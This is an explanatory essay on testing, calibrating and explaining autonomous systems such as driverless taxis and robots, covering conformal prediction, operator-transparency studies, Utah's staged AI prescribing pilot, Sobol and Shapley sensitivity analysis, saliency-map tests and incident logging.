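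Showing that serious failures are sufficiently rare can require an impractical amount of testing. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Developers therefore also count milder events, such as hard braking, and run simulations. Both methods assume that the milder or simulated events predict the serious ones.

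### Checking stated confidence

A failure rate is an average over many trials, but an operator wants to know about the current case. Many systems attach a confidence to each decision. To check whether it is calibrated, an engineer groups past decisions by stated confidence and compares that confidence with each group's actual success rate. If a delivery robot reported 90% confidence on 200 runs and completed 150 of them, its success rate was 75% and its confidence was 15 points too high. With 200 runs, the success rate could be off by about six points either way by chance, so the robot is clearly overconfident, but the size of the error is less certain.

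To summarise all the groups in one number, engineers often use the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total. If the robot also reported 60% confidence on 100 runs and completed 58, its ECE is (200/300) × 15 + (100/300) × 2, or about 10.7 points.

This kind of overconfidence is often easy to correct. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time tended to be overconfident, and that dividing a network's raw scores by a single constant before converting them to probabilities removed much of the error. The engineer chooses the constant using past data, so the correction works only while new cases resemble the old ones. When Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested calibrated networks on increasingly distorted images in 2019, the calibration got worse.

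Well-calibrated confidence can also be useless. A robot that succeeds on 75% of its runs and reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the operator decide which runs to watch.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the question of whether a system's confidence is right. It uses the system's past errors to put a margin around each new prediction. Suppose the taxi predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now, and the engineer wants a region that contains the pedestrian 90% of the time:

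1. Collect 99 past cases that the taxi did not learn from.
2. Score each one by its error, here the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.4 metres.
4. Around each new prediction, draw a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres.

The rank is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the new case is of the same sort as the other 99, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that its error is among the lowest 90, in which case the pedestrian is inside the circle. This holds even if the taxi's predictions are bad, but the circle will then be large.

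Step 4 assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. Driving can easily violate this assumption because successive video frames resemble one another, the seasons change, and pedestrians react to what the taxi does. The 90% is also an average over all cases. If four-fifths of the cases are in daylight and the circle works for 99% of those, it could work for only 54% of the cases at night and the average would still be 90%. The sample of 99 cases is also small. Another engineer who followed the same steps with a different 99 could easily get a circle that works 85% or 94% of the time.

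In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to the choices of robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several next steps, conformal prediction discards those that are implausible given past cases, and the robot asks a person for help if more than one remains. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it should ask which one. An operator can act on a question like this immediately, which is harder to do with a percentage.

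### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

All these methods fail when conditions differ from those in the data, so a system also needs a way to detect this. A common approach is to measure how far a new input lies from the training inputs, using the numbers the network computes internally. The engineer sets a threshold distance that, say, 5% of familiar inputs would exceed, and the system raises an alarm whenever an input exceeds it. Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and treat disagreement among their outputs as a sign that the input is new.

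Both approaches can miss unfamiliar inputs, because such inputs don't always look unusual by the chosen measure. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained to model photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs. Several networks can also give the same wrong answer, particularly if they learned from the same data.

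Even a good detector may raise too many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 scenes the taxi encounters in a week are truly unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones. A safety driver would soon learn to ignore it. An unfamiliar scene is also not necessarily dangerous. The taxi may handle a bus in a new colour well, while the shadow that makes it brake is familiar.

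### A robot's estimate of its own competence

Operators usually assign whole tasks, and high confidence in every step does not justify high confidence in the task. If a rover's task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the rover completes the task only 82% of the time.

A robot can estimate its competence by simulating a task before attempting it. The operator first defines success, for example that the rover reaches Waypoint B within ten minutes with at least a fifth of its battery left. The software then simulates the task a few hundred times, varying uncertain conditions such as wheel slip. If 164 of 200 simulated runs succeed, the rover reports an estimated 82% chance of success. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, who call this outcome assessment, have also had robots repeat the estimate during a task when events differ from the simulation's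 predictions.

The estimate assumes that the simulation includes whatever could go wrong. If the rover's map omits a staircase, the simulated rover will cross that spot safely in all 200 runs. An alternative is to train a second model on the robot's record of real successes and failures. This can capture problems that nobody simulated, but only after the robot has failed often enough to provide examples, and such failures cannot be allowed in a nuclear waste store.

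### Showing operators the plan, the reasoning and the uncertainty

These estimates help only if the operator makes better decisions with them. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which describes what an operator's display should contain. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) summarises the model's three levels. Level 1 is the system's goals and proposed actions, level 2 is its reasoning, and level 3 is the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are. Chen's group later revised the model so that information also flows from the person to the machine.

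A good display should make operators accept more of the correct advice and reject more of the wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured the two separately. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with a maximum of 25 seconds per choice. Software called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions the display showed little more than how the Recommender weighed speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half it also showed how the Recommender had calculated each vehicle's scores, which conditions (such as rain) it had taken into account, and what it expected them to do. The results for the 64 students who saw no confidence labels were as follows:

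| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Perceived workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Over 100 missions, the fuller display led students to accept about four more of the 75 correct suggestions, but they still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from roughly 82% with the sparser display to 87% with the fuller one. Students had been 84% accurate in practice missions without the Recommender, so its advice may not have helped with the sparser display.

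Students who saw the fuller display did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display contained the evidence against it. The Recommender went wrong by overlooking a condition or miscalculating its effect, so a student could have found the missing symbol or the wrong number by comparing the graph with the map. Many students seem to have taken the graph as a reason to agree with the advice and not used it to check.

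The other 67 students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The labels were perfectly calibrated: the advice was right in 90% of the highly confident missions and 60% of the somewhat confident ones, and the students knew these figures. Yet the labels brought no overall gain. When the Recommender was highly confident, students accepted 91% of its correct advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, the figures were 87% and 74%. The labels changed how willing students were to agree, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. On the highly confident missions they chose correctly about 88% of the time, slightly less than the 90% they would have achieved by accepting everything.

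People may check more carefully when they expect errors. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable a system's advice would be. More information did help participants reject wrong advice from an unreliable system, but not from a reliable one. If people do check less when they expect fewer errors, engineers face a problem, because operators will pay less attention to the display that could reveal a system's remaining errors as the system improves.

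Letting operators choose when to see the reasoning did not improve accuracy in the two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). Participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 never asked for it. The group also pooled six of its experiments and found that, on average, fuller displays led people to accept correct advice more often, work faster and trust the automation more, with less workload. However, fuller displays did not lead people to reject wrong advice more often, and made them more inclined to agree.

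Studies by other groups are more varied. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 papers on safety-critical work. Where participants evaluated a system's proposals, three studies found that transparency improved both the acceptance of good proposals and the rejection of bad ones, and one found no effect. Response times rose in some studies and fell in others. Only two of the 17 papers reported a higher workload. Twelve used people with no expertise in the task, so the review provides less evidence about professionals. One of the papers that used professionals tested licensed nuclear operators. In one of its experiments, separate screens displayed the activities of an automated system that ran the whole plant. The operators became worse at detecting deviations in the plant, perhaps because the extra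 screens drew their attention away from it.

Meta-analyses disagree about whether transparency improves performance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves performance on average. With so few studies, this result is compatible with a real benefit, but it also suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the design of the display and the task.

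An explanation given before the work starts may be more useful than one given during it. Pharmer and colleagues had students steer a simulated ship with advice that was right 87.5% of the time. In an earlier study, students had followed similar advice only 71% of the time, and had often rejected it when it conflicted with the navigation rules they knew. When the researchers changed the software to account for those rules and told participants so in the instructions, compliance and safety improved. Because both the software and the instructions changed, the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. In a second experiment, showing the software's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

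The least favourable result comes from a study of trained pilots. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave 24 US Army aviators several tasks at once, along with software that could take over some of the tasks when the workload grew too high. Showing the pilots what the software was doing and why increased their workload, reduced their understanding of the situation and did not significantly increase their trust. Pilots did better when they could decide whether to hand over a task. The researchers recommend hiding the reasoning by default and offering it on request.

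The students choosing vehicles had up to 25 seconds to make one decision, whereas the pilots were already busy with other tasks, as a safety driver in traffic would be. For someone that busy, a short alert tied to a specific action is probably safer than a running account of the software's reasoning. The fuller account suits a dispatcher who approves routes one at a time, but the dispatcher should also have to check something before approving, such as which road closures the planner took into account.

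### Extending trust in stages

Operators and regulators can also limit what a system may do until it has a record. In October 2026, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, the state allowed software from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with doctors' oversight loosening in three stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details, to which the table adds what a spotless record would establish:

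| Stage | What the doctor does | Upper bound on the error rate if the doctor finds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | 3% |
| 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them | 0.6%, if the doctor reviews them all |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

Utah's AI pilot for prescribing acne treatment has an unusually clear operating domain. It covers only adults in Utah whose acne is not severe, and only treatments applied to the skin. The software uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from pre-approved treatments, and cannot devise its own. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. The arrangement therefore depends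 on the software recognising such cases, and success with mild acne is little evidence that it can.

The software is unlikely to have a spotless record. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier use. At 96%, we would expect about four disagreements in the first 100 patients. Doctors also disagree with one another, so the number of disagreements matters less than how many of them would have harmed someone. Agreement also doesn't show that a treatment worked, because a doctor who reviews a prescription on the day the software issues it cannot yet know whether the patient's skin will improve or react badly.

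What counts as a case also matters. ASCO AI in Oncology counts the stages in patients, while Sunil counts them in prescriptions. The difference is important because the pilot includes refills, and five prescriptions for the same patient are not five independent trials. An earlier Utah pilot, in which software renews existing prescriptions, counted renewals separately for each class of drug. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor had to check the first 250 renewals in each class before the software could act alone in that class, so a good record with blood-pressure drugs did not allow it to renew antidepressants unchecked.

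After that, doctors check about 10% of renewals at random. Such sampling can detect common faults but is slow to detect rare ones. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a doctor samples 20 a week, the doctor has an 18% chance of seeing an error in a given week. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board also raised concerns about the renewal pilot. A weekly sample is easier to defend for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and reversible, than for drugs that can be fatal.

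Anyone who copies the staged design should add rules for returning the software to an earlier stage. Completing 100 cases justifies moving forward only if the results were good, so the plan should state in advance how many harmful errors would send the software back a stage. The software should also go back a stage after a major update, because the old version produced the earlier results.

### Is tested reliability enough?

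None of the Utah stages requires the software to explain its decisions. The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach in 2019, arguing that where knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it is in medicine, verifying that a system's results are accurate matters more than explaining how it produces them. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because they could see that it worked. Medicine has also often had convincing explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London added that insisting on explanations could lead to deaths if it makes hospitals choose less accurate systems. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued similarly in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain individual medical decisions, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

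The usual objection to relying on tests is that they reveal little about conditions they did not include. The best-known example is a model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those records had the same pattern. The researchers found it because they could read the model's rules. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern without their being able to see it.

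Reading the rule revealed the error more quickly than a trial would have, and without harming anyone. A defender of testing can argue that the researchers ran the wrong test, because the records showed what happened to patients whom doctors had already treated, while the hospital wanted to know what would happen if it changed the treatment. A careful trial of the model in use might have revealed the error, but only by counting asthma patients who came to harm, and someone would first have had to think of counting them separately.

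Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew it was medically absurd. They would probably have missed a false rule that sounded plausible, so the example does not show that explanations can replace tests. Explanations are most useful for showing testers where to look. The safety driver had seen the car stop every time, and would have had no reason to test that situation further if the display had not shown that the planner had ignored a cyclist.

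A system needs more explanation when testing can establish less about it. Cases of mild acne are plentiful and similar, and most errors do little harm, so a few hundred well-chosen trials can provide much of the evidence needed to trust a system. Testing a vehicle's rate of fatal crashes would take 275 million miles of driving, which no developer can do before each software update. Engineers then have to infer from limited trials how the system will behave in untested conditions, and for that they need to know what its behaviour depends on.

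## Finding which parameters dominate the behaviour

Engineers and certifiers have four kinds of parameter to consider when they ask what dominates the driverless taxi's behaviour. Inputs are what the software receives, such as camera pixels and radar readings. Design settings are values that engineers choose, such as the detection threshold. Environmental conditions include rain and the grip of the road. Learned weights are the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. The response depends on which kind dominates. An engineer can change a setting in an afternoon, but has to retrain the network to change its weights, and can deal with rain only by making the taxi drive differently in it or keeping it off the road.

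Sensitivity analysis measures how much a system's output changes when its parameters change. The engineer has to express the output as a number, and the ranking of the parameters can depend on which number the engineer chooses.

### Local derivatives

Once a car's software detects an obstacle, the car needs a distance

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop, where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 18.75 metres while braking, or 26.25 metres in all.

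Suppose these values vary from stop to stop, with standard deviations of 1 m/s, 0.1 s and 1 m/s². The simplest way to rank them is to change each one slightly, see how fast d changes, and multiply that rate by the parameter's standard deviation. Squaring the results gives each parameter's share of the variance in stopping distance.

| Parameter | Rate of change of d | Effect of one standard deviation | Share of variance |
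|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | t + v/a = 3.0 | 3.0 m | 43% |
| Delay | v = 15 | 1.5 m | 11% |
| Braking | −v²/(2a²) = −3.1 | 3.1 m | 46% |

On a slippery road, where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the shares become 16%, 1% and 83%. Speed and braking mattered about equally on the dry road, but now braking accounts for about five times as much of the variance as speed. A ranking therefore holds only for the conditions used to calculate it.

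This method takes four runs of the system, one at the usual values and three that each change one parameter. It treats the relationship as a straight line, which is only a rough approximation on the slippery road. If braking drops from 3 to 2 m/s², the car needs another 18.75 metres to stop, but the straight line predicts only 12.5. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. They consider local derivatives best suited to values that are not uncertain, such as a threshold the engineer is about to set.

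### Sobol indices

For parameters that vary widely, engineers can sample the whole range and divide up the variance of the results. The first-order Sobol index of a parameter xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[d | xᵢ]) / Var(d).

It is the share of the variance that xᵢ explains by itself. The total index,

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(d | all parameters except xᵢ)] / Var(d),

also includes every interaction in which xᵢ takes part. A parameter with a low first-order index and a high total index matters mainly in combination with others.

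We can apply this to the car by giving each parameter a uniform distribution with the same standard deviation as before. Braking on the slippery road then ranges from about 1.3 to 4.7 m/s².

| Parameter | Dry road: first-order | Dry road: total | Slippery road: first-order | Slippery road: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 41% | 42% | 12% | 13% |
| Delay | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Braking | 48% | 49% | 86% | 88% |

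The parameters rank in the same order as with derivatives, but the derivatives understated how much stopping distances vary on the slippery road. They gave a standard deviation of about 14 metres, compared with 18 metres over the full range.

The usual sampling scheme needs N(n + 2) runs for n parameters, where N is the size of the base sample. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), which concerns wireless links between vehicles and roadside equipment, used N = 8,192. With that N, even three parameters would take 40,960 runs, which is quick for a formula but slow for a driving simulator.

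Engineers reduce the amount of computation in two ways. As *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) explains, they often begin with the Morris method, which identifies the most influential parameters with relatively little computation by changing one at a time from several starting points. They can also fit a fast approximate model, called a surrogate, and analyse that. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) used a surrogate that explained 93% of the variation in held-out simulations, and found that a wheel's outer radius affected pulling performance most. Sobol indices don't show whether a larger wheel is better or worse, so the researchers also plotted performance against radius and found a peak between about 9 and 12 centimetres.

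Werling and colleagues show how a ranking can lead to a design change. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, a vehicle in a congested neighbouring lane sticks out into the car's path. They simulated 100,000 such encounters and estimated a rate of injuries about ten times what the design allowed. Plots of risk against each parameter suggested that the car's own speed dominated, because a faster car detected the obstacle later and took longer to stop. More accurate brake control would have helped little. They limited how much faster the car could go than traffic in the next lane, because lowering the system's maximum speed would have made it much less useful. The best remedy may therefore be a new rule rather than just a lower value for the dominant parameter.

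### Shapley values

Sobol indices describe variation across many stops, but an engineer may want to know why one stop was so long. Suppose the car usually stops in 26.25 metres but once took 63. It was travelling at 18 m/s instead of 15 and braking at 3 m/s² instead of 6, with the usual delay. How much each difference adds depends on which one the engineer changes first. Changing the speed first adds 9.75 metres, and the weaker braking then adds 27. Changing the braking first adds 18.75 metres, and the higher speed then adds 18.

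Shapley values settle this by averaging over every order. Speed gets 13.9 metres, braking gets 22.9, and the unchanged delay gets none. Together they account for the full 36.75-metre difference. In general,

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)],

where the sum runs over every group C of parameters that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of parameters in the group. Here f(C) is the output when the parameters in C have their actual values and the others have their usual ones.

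The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority, so each party gets a third of the credit. Shapley values are the only division that meets four conditions:

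- the shares add up to the whole difference;
- players who always contribute equally get equal shares;
- players who never contribute get nothing;
- when two games are combined, the shares combine in the same way.

These conditions make the division consistent, but the result still depends on what the engineer chooses as usual values.

The table compares the cost of the methods, for the car's three parameters and for the 38 features of the bike-sharing policy discussed earlier.

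| Method | When to use it | Runs for 3 parameters | Runs for 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local derivatives | For small changes around one operating point | 4 | 39 |
| Morris, 10 starting points | To find parameters that can be ignored | 40 | 390 |
| Sobol, N = 1,000 | For variation across a whole range | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | To explain one case against one baseline | 8 | About 275 billion |

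If each run is a ten-second simulated drive, 40,000 runs take one computer nearly five days. Engineers cannot calculate exact Shapley values for 38 features this way, so they estimate the values from a random sample of feature groups or orderings.

### Policies that act over time

A policy's output could mean its next action or everything that follows from that action, and a feature can affect one without affecting the other. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that navigates by road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right, but both turnings lead to the destination by equally long routes. If the vehicle ignores distances and turns at random when it cannot see the direction, seeing the direction raises the probability of turning right from 50% to 100%. The direction therefore gets all the credit for the action but none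 for the expected return. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, so seeing the direction raises the expected return from 4 to 9.

These figures depend on what the vehicle would do without the information. If the vehicle could also recognise each junction from the distance, direction and distance would receive equal credit. Another common mistake is to apply Shapley values to the policy's estimate of its future reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) showed that this explains neither how the policy acts nor how well it performs. For example, the distance on a sign may help predict the reward even if the vehicle never uses it to choose a turn.

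The dominant parameters can also change within a second. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) divided the gait of a simulated running robot into phases and fitted a readable model to each. Height was important in one phase. In the next, the front thigh became more important and control of the front foot dominated. An average over the whole gait would have hidden this shift.

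To explain a recurring habit, Rachum and colleagues suggest using their behaviour measure m(π) as the output in a Shapley calculation. Features would then get credit for how often the taxi brakes hard on clear roads, rather than for a single stop. Ranking learned weights by the derivatives of m(π) is less useful, because knowing which of millions of weights has the largest derivative seldom helps. Testing whole components of the network is usually more informative.

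### Saliency maps and their tests

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, usually as coloured patches over the image. Some methods calculate the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Others blur or cover part of the image and measure how the output changes.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a saliency map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and making the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this test. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the network on the altered images. Removing important pixels should reduce accuracy much more than removing random ones, but for several methods it did not.

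A failure can also come from the test itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that results depend on the size of the removed patches and what replaces them. If a grey square replaces a patch, the output may change because the network's training images had no such squares, not because the patch is missing.

Saliency maps raised a further problem when researchers used them to infer the strategies of game-playing agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, and only three of those claims had further experimental support. They tested some typical claims by changing the games. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. One agent's map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned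 to aim at tunnels. But when they moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the screen, the highlighted area did not reliably follow the tunnel.

In a second game, Amidar, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent played worse by different amounts, but the maps stayed nearly the same, so they could not have shown which changes would do the most harm. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

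In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up saliency over whole objects, such as the ball or the bricks, and compared agents trained with different algorithms. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for two algorithms that estimate the value of each action (DQN and QR-DQN), compared with about 20% for two that adjust the policy directly (A2C and PPO). When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score and the wall affected none of the agents.

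Three other saliency methods showed the same pattern. Here the maps pointed to a weakness that the agents' scores had not revealed, and the colour change confirmed it. However, someone has to decide in advance which objects to count, so this approach could miss the taxi's problem if nobody listed shadows.

These methods would be easier to judge on a system whose workings are completely known. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari 2600 game console in software so that researchers can trace every pixel back to the instructions that produced it. Their version matches the reference emulator's memory and screen exactly on all 64 games they tested. It also provides derivatives, though these come from a smoothed version of the console's yes-or-no logic. So far they have shown only that such tests are feasible, with a small demonstration that traces the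 joystick's effect on the screen.

### How rankings mislead

Sobol indices assume that parameters vary independently, which they often do not. Suppose the car slows down when the road is slippery, so that speed and braking have a correlation of 0.5. With the dry-road figures, the variance of the stopping distance falls by about 45%, because low speed compensates for weak braking. That reduction comes from the two parameters together, so their separate shares no longer have a clear meaning. Correlation can also increase danger. Werling and colleagues point out that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery. An analysis that treats these effects as independent will underestimate how often they occur together.

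*Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on ground vehicle design, uses Shapley values for correlated parameters. These values come in two versions, which can disagree. Suppose the taxi's braking software uses a friction estimate but ignores its rain sensor. The first version measures what each reading reveals about the decision, so it gives the rain sensor credit because rain predicts friction. The second mixes readings from different occasions and correctly gives the unused sensor no credit, but it may test the software on impossible combinations, such as a downpour on a dry road. An engineer would use the first version to predict the taxi's decisions and the second to find out which sensor the software uses.

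Testing one parameter at a time can miss an important one altogether. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data about how far away a sensor detects another vehicle. They first changed four factors one at a time, in 100 simulated experiments, and concluded that the other vehicle's angle did not matter. They then tested all 16 combinations of high and low values, in 96 experiments, and found that it did. The formula behind the data was

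y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise,

where x₂ is the angle, x₃ is the car's speed, and each factor is −1 when low and +1 when high. At low speed the two terms containing the angle cancel out, so changing the angle has no effect. At high speed they reinforce each other. The first experiment changed the angle only at low speed, so more repetitions would not have revealed its effect.

Ranking parameters by variance can also miss a rare danger. Suppose one stop in 10,000 is on ice, where the car brakes at only 1.5 m/s² and needs about 83 metres. The longest possible stop on a dry road, with the ranges used above, is about 44 metres. Ice then accounts for roughly 1% of the variance but for every stop longer than 50 metres. An engineer concerned about crashes should therefore analyse the probability of exceeding 50 metres rather than the distance itself. Another option is the Cramér–von Mises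 index, which *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) describes alongside the Sobol index. It measures how a parameter changes the whole distribution of results, although a very rare condition may still get a low score.

Ranking parameters by their effect on a poorly chosen output can favour settings that make a system fail. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, trained 9,600 policies for simulated robots and tested each in a second simulator with different physics. They used Shapley values to rank the training settings by their effect on the gap between a policy's scores in the two simulators. The learning rate, which controls how far each training update changes the network, mattered most for the PPO algorithm. Choosing settings by this analysis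 made policies transfer better. But a robot that falls over in both simulators also has a small gap, so an engineer should check the scores themselves.

Ranking parameters by influence shows which ones account for variation in an output, but not the reason for the output. If every car had a delay of exactly 0.5 s, delay would account for none of the variance, yet it would still add 7.5 metres to every stop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise notes that saliency maps and similar methods show which inputs matter but not how the network uses them. A bright patch over a cyclist could mean that the taxi is avoiding the cyclist or that it has mistaken the cyclist for a road sign, and people easily assume the first. A high ranking also does not establish what caused a particular crash, because that requires investigating the crash itself.

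### Ranking the components of a walking robot

Engineers can test how much a component influences a physical robot's behaviour by disrupting the component's signal. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) replaced the motion and ground-force readings of a soft four-legged robot with random noise, and the robot walked significantly worse. This suggests that the readings mattered, but the policy had probably never encountered such noise, so some of the decline may have come from the noise itself rather than the missing information.

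*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) reduces this problem by using real signals from the wrong moment. The researchers trained controllers that make legged robots copy a reference motion. Two components, called encoders, summarise the motion for the policy. A wavelet encoder splits it into frequency bands, and an unstructured encoder learns its own summary. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated robots in parallel and, at every control step, shuffled one encoder's output among them. Each robot then received a realistic signal that belonged to another robot. For the humanoid, the errors in joint position were:

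| Wavelet encoder | Unstructured encoder | Error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.2035 |
| Shuffled | Intact | 0.2036 |
| Intact | Shuffled | 0.2225 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.2224 |

Shapley values, which average over both orders, assign the entire increase of 0.0189 radians (about one degree) to the unstructured encoder. The four-legged robot relied on the wavelet encoder instead.

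The researchers checked this ranking by improving a component instead of disrupting it. They gave the policy the wavelet encoder's detailed output in place of a summary. As the ranking implied, the four-legged robot then copied motions substantially better, while the humanoid hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than repeating the shuffling would have been, because a flaw in the shuffling method could not have produced the same result.

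The humanoid's wavelet encoder still carries useful information, since a policy trained with that encoder alone can follow motions. But the policy trained with both encoders did not use it as a backup. When the researchers shuffled the unstructured encoder's output, keeping the wavelet encoder intact made no difference. Having two working encoders therefore does not mean that either can replace the other in this robot.

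## Recording what the system perceived and decided

A parameter ranking describes how a system tends to behave. To explain a particular event, an investigator needs to know what the system perceived and did at the time, which is possible only if someone arranged beforehand to keep the data. Suppose the driverless taxi brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits it. By the time anyone examines the scene, the shadow has moved. A record of speed and brake pressure will show that the taxi braked hard, but not whether the cause was a false detection, a planning error or a remote operator's mistaken instruction.

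### What to log

| Data | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Was there anything on the road? |
| Internal estimates, such as detected objects and their predicted paths | Did the software register what was there? |
| Options considered, with their scores | Why did it brake instead of steering? |
| Rules or conditions that triggered the choice | Why did it brake so hard? |
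| Commands and actual movement | Did the brakes do what the software requested? |
| Human inputs, including remote ones | Did a person intervene or give the car wrong information? |
| Versions of the software, map and settings | Can engineers reproduce the event, and did a later update fix the fault? |

Rejected options are easy to record if the software already scores them. A planner that compares a dozen trajectories could store the best three, which would answer many "why not?" questions.

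Teams can easily forget to record human inputs. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an example in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Without a record of that exchange, the car would appear to have made the mistake by itself. The exchange does not show why the assistant gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB is still investigating.

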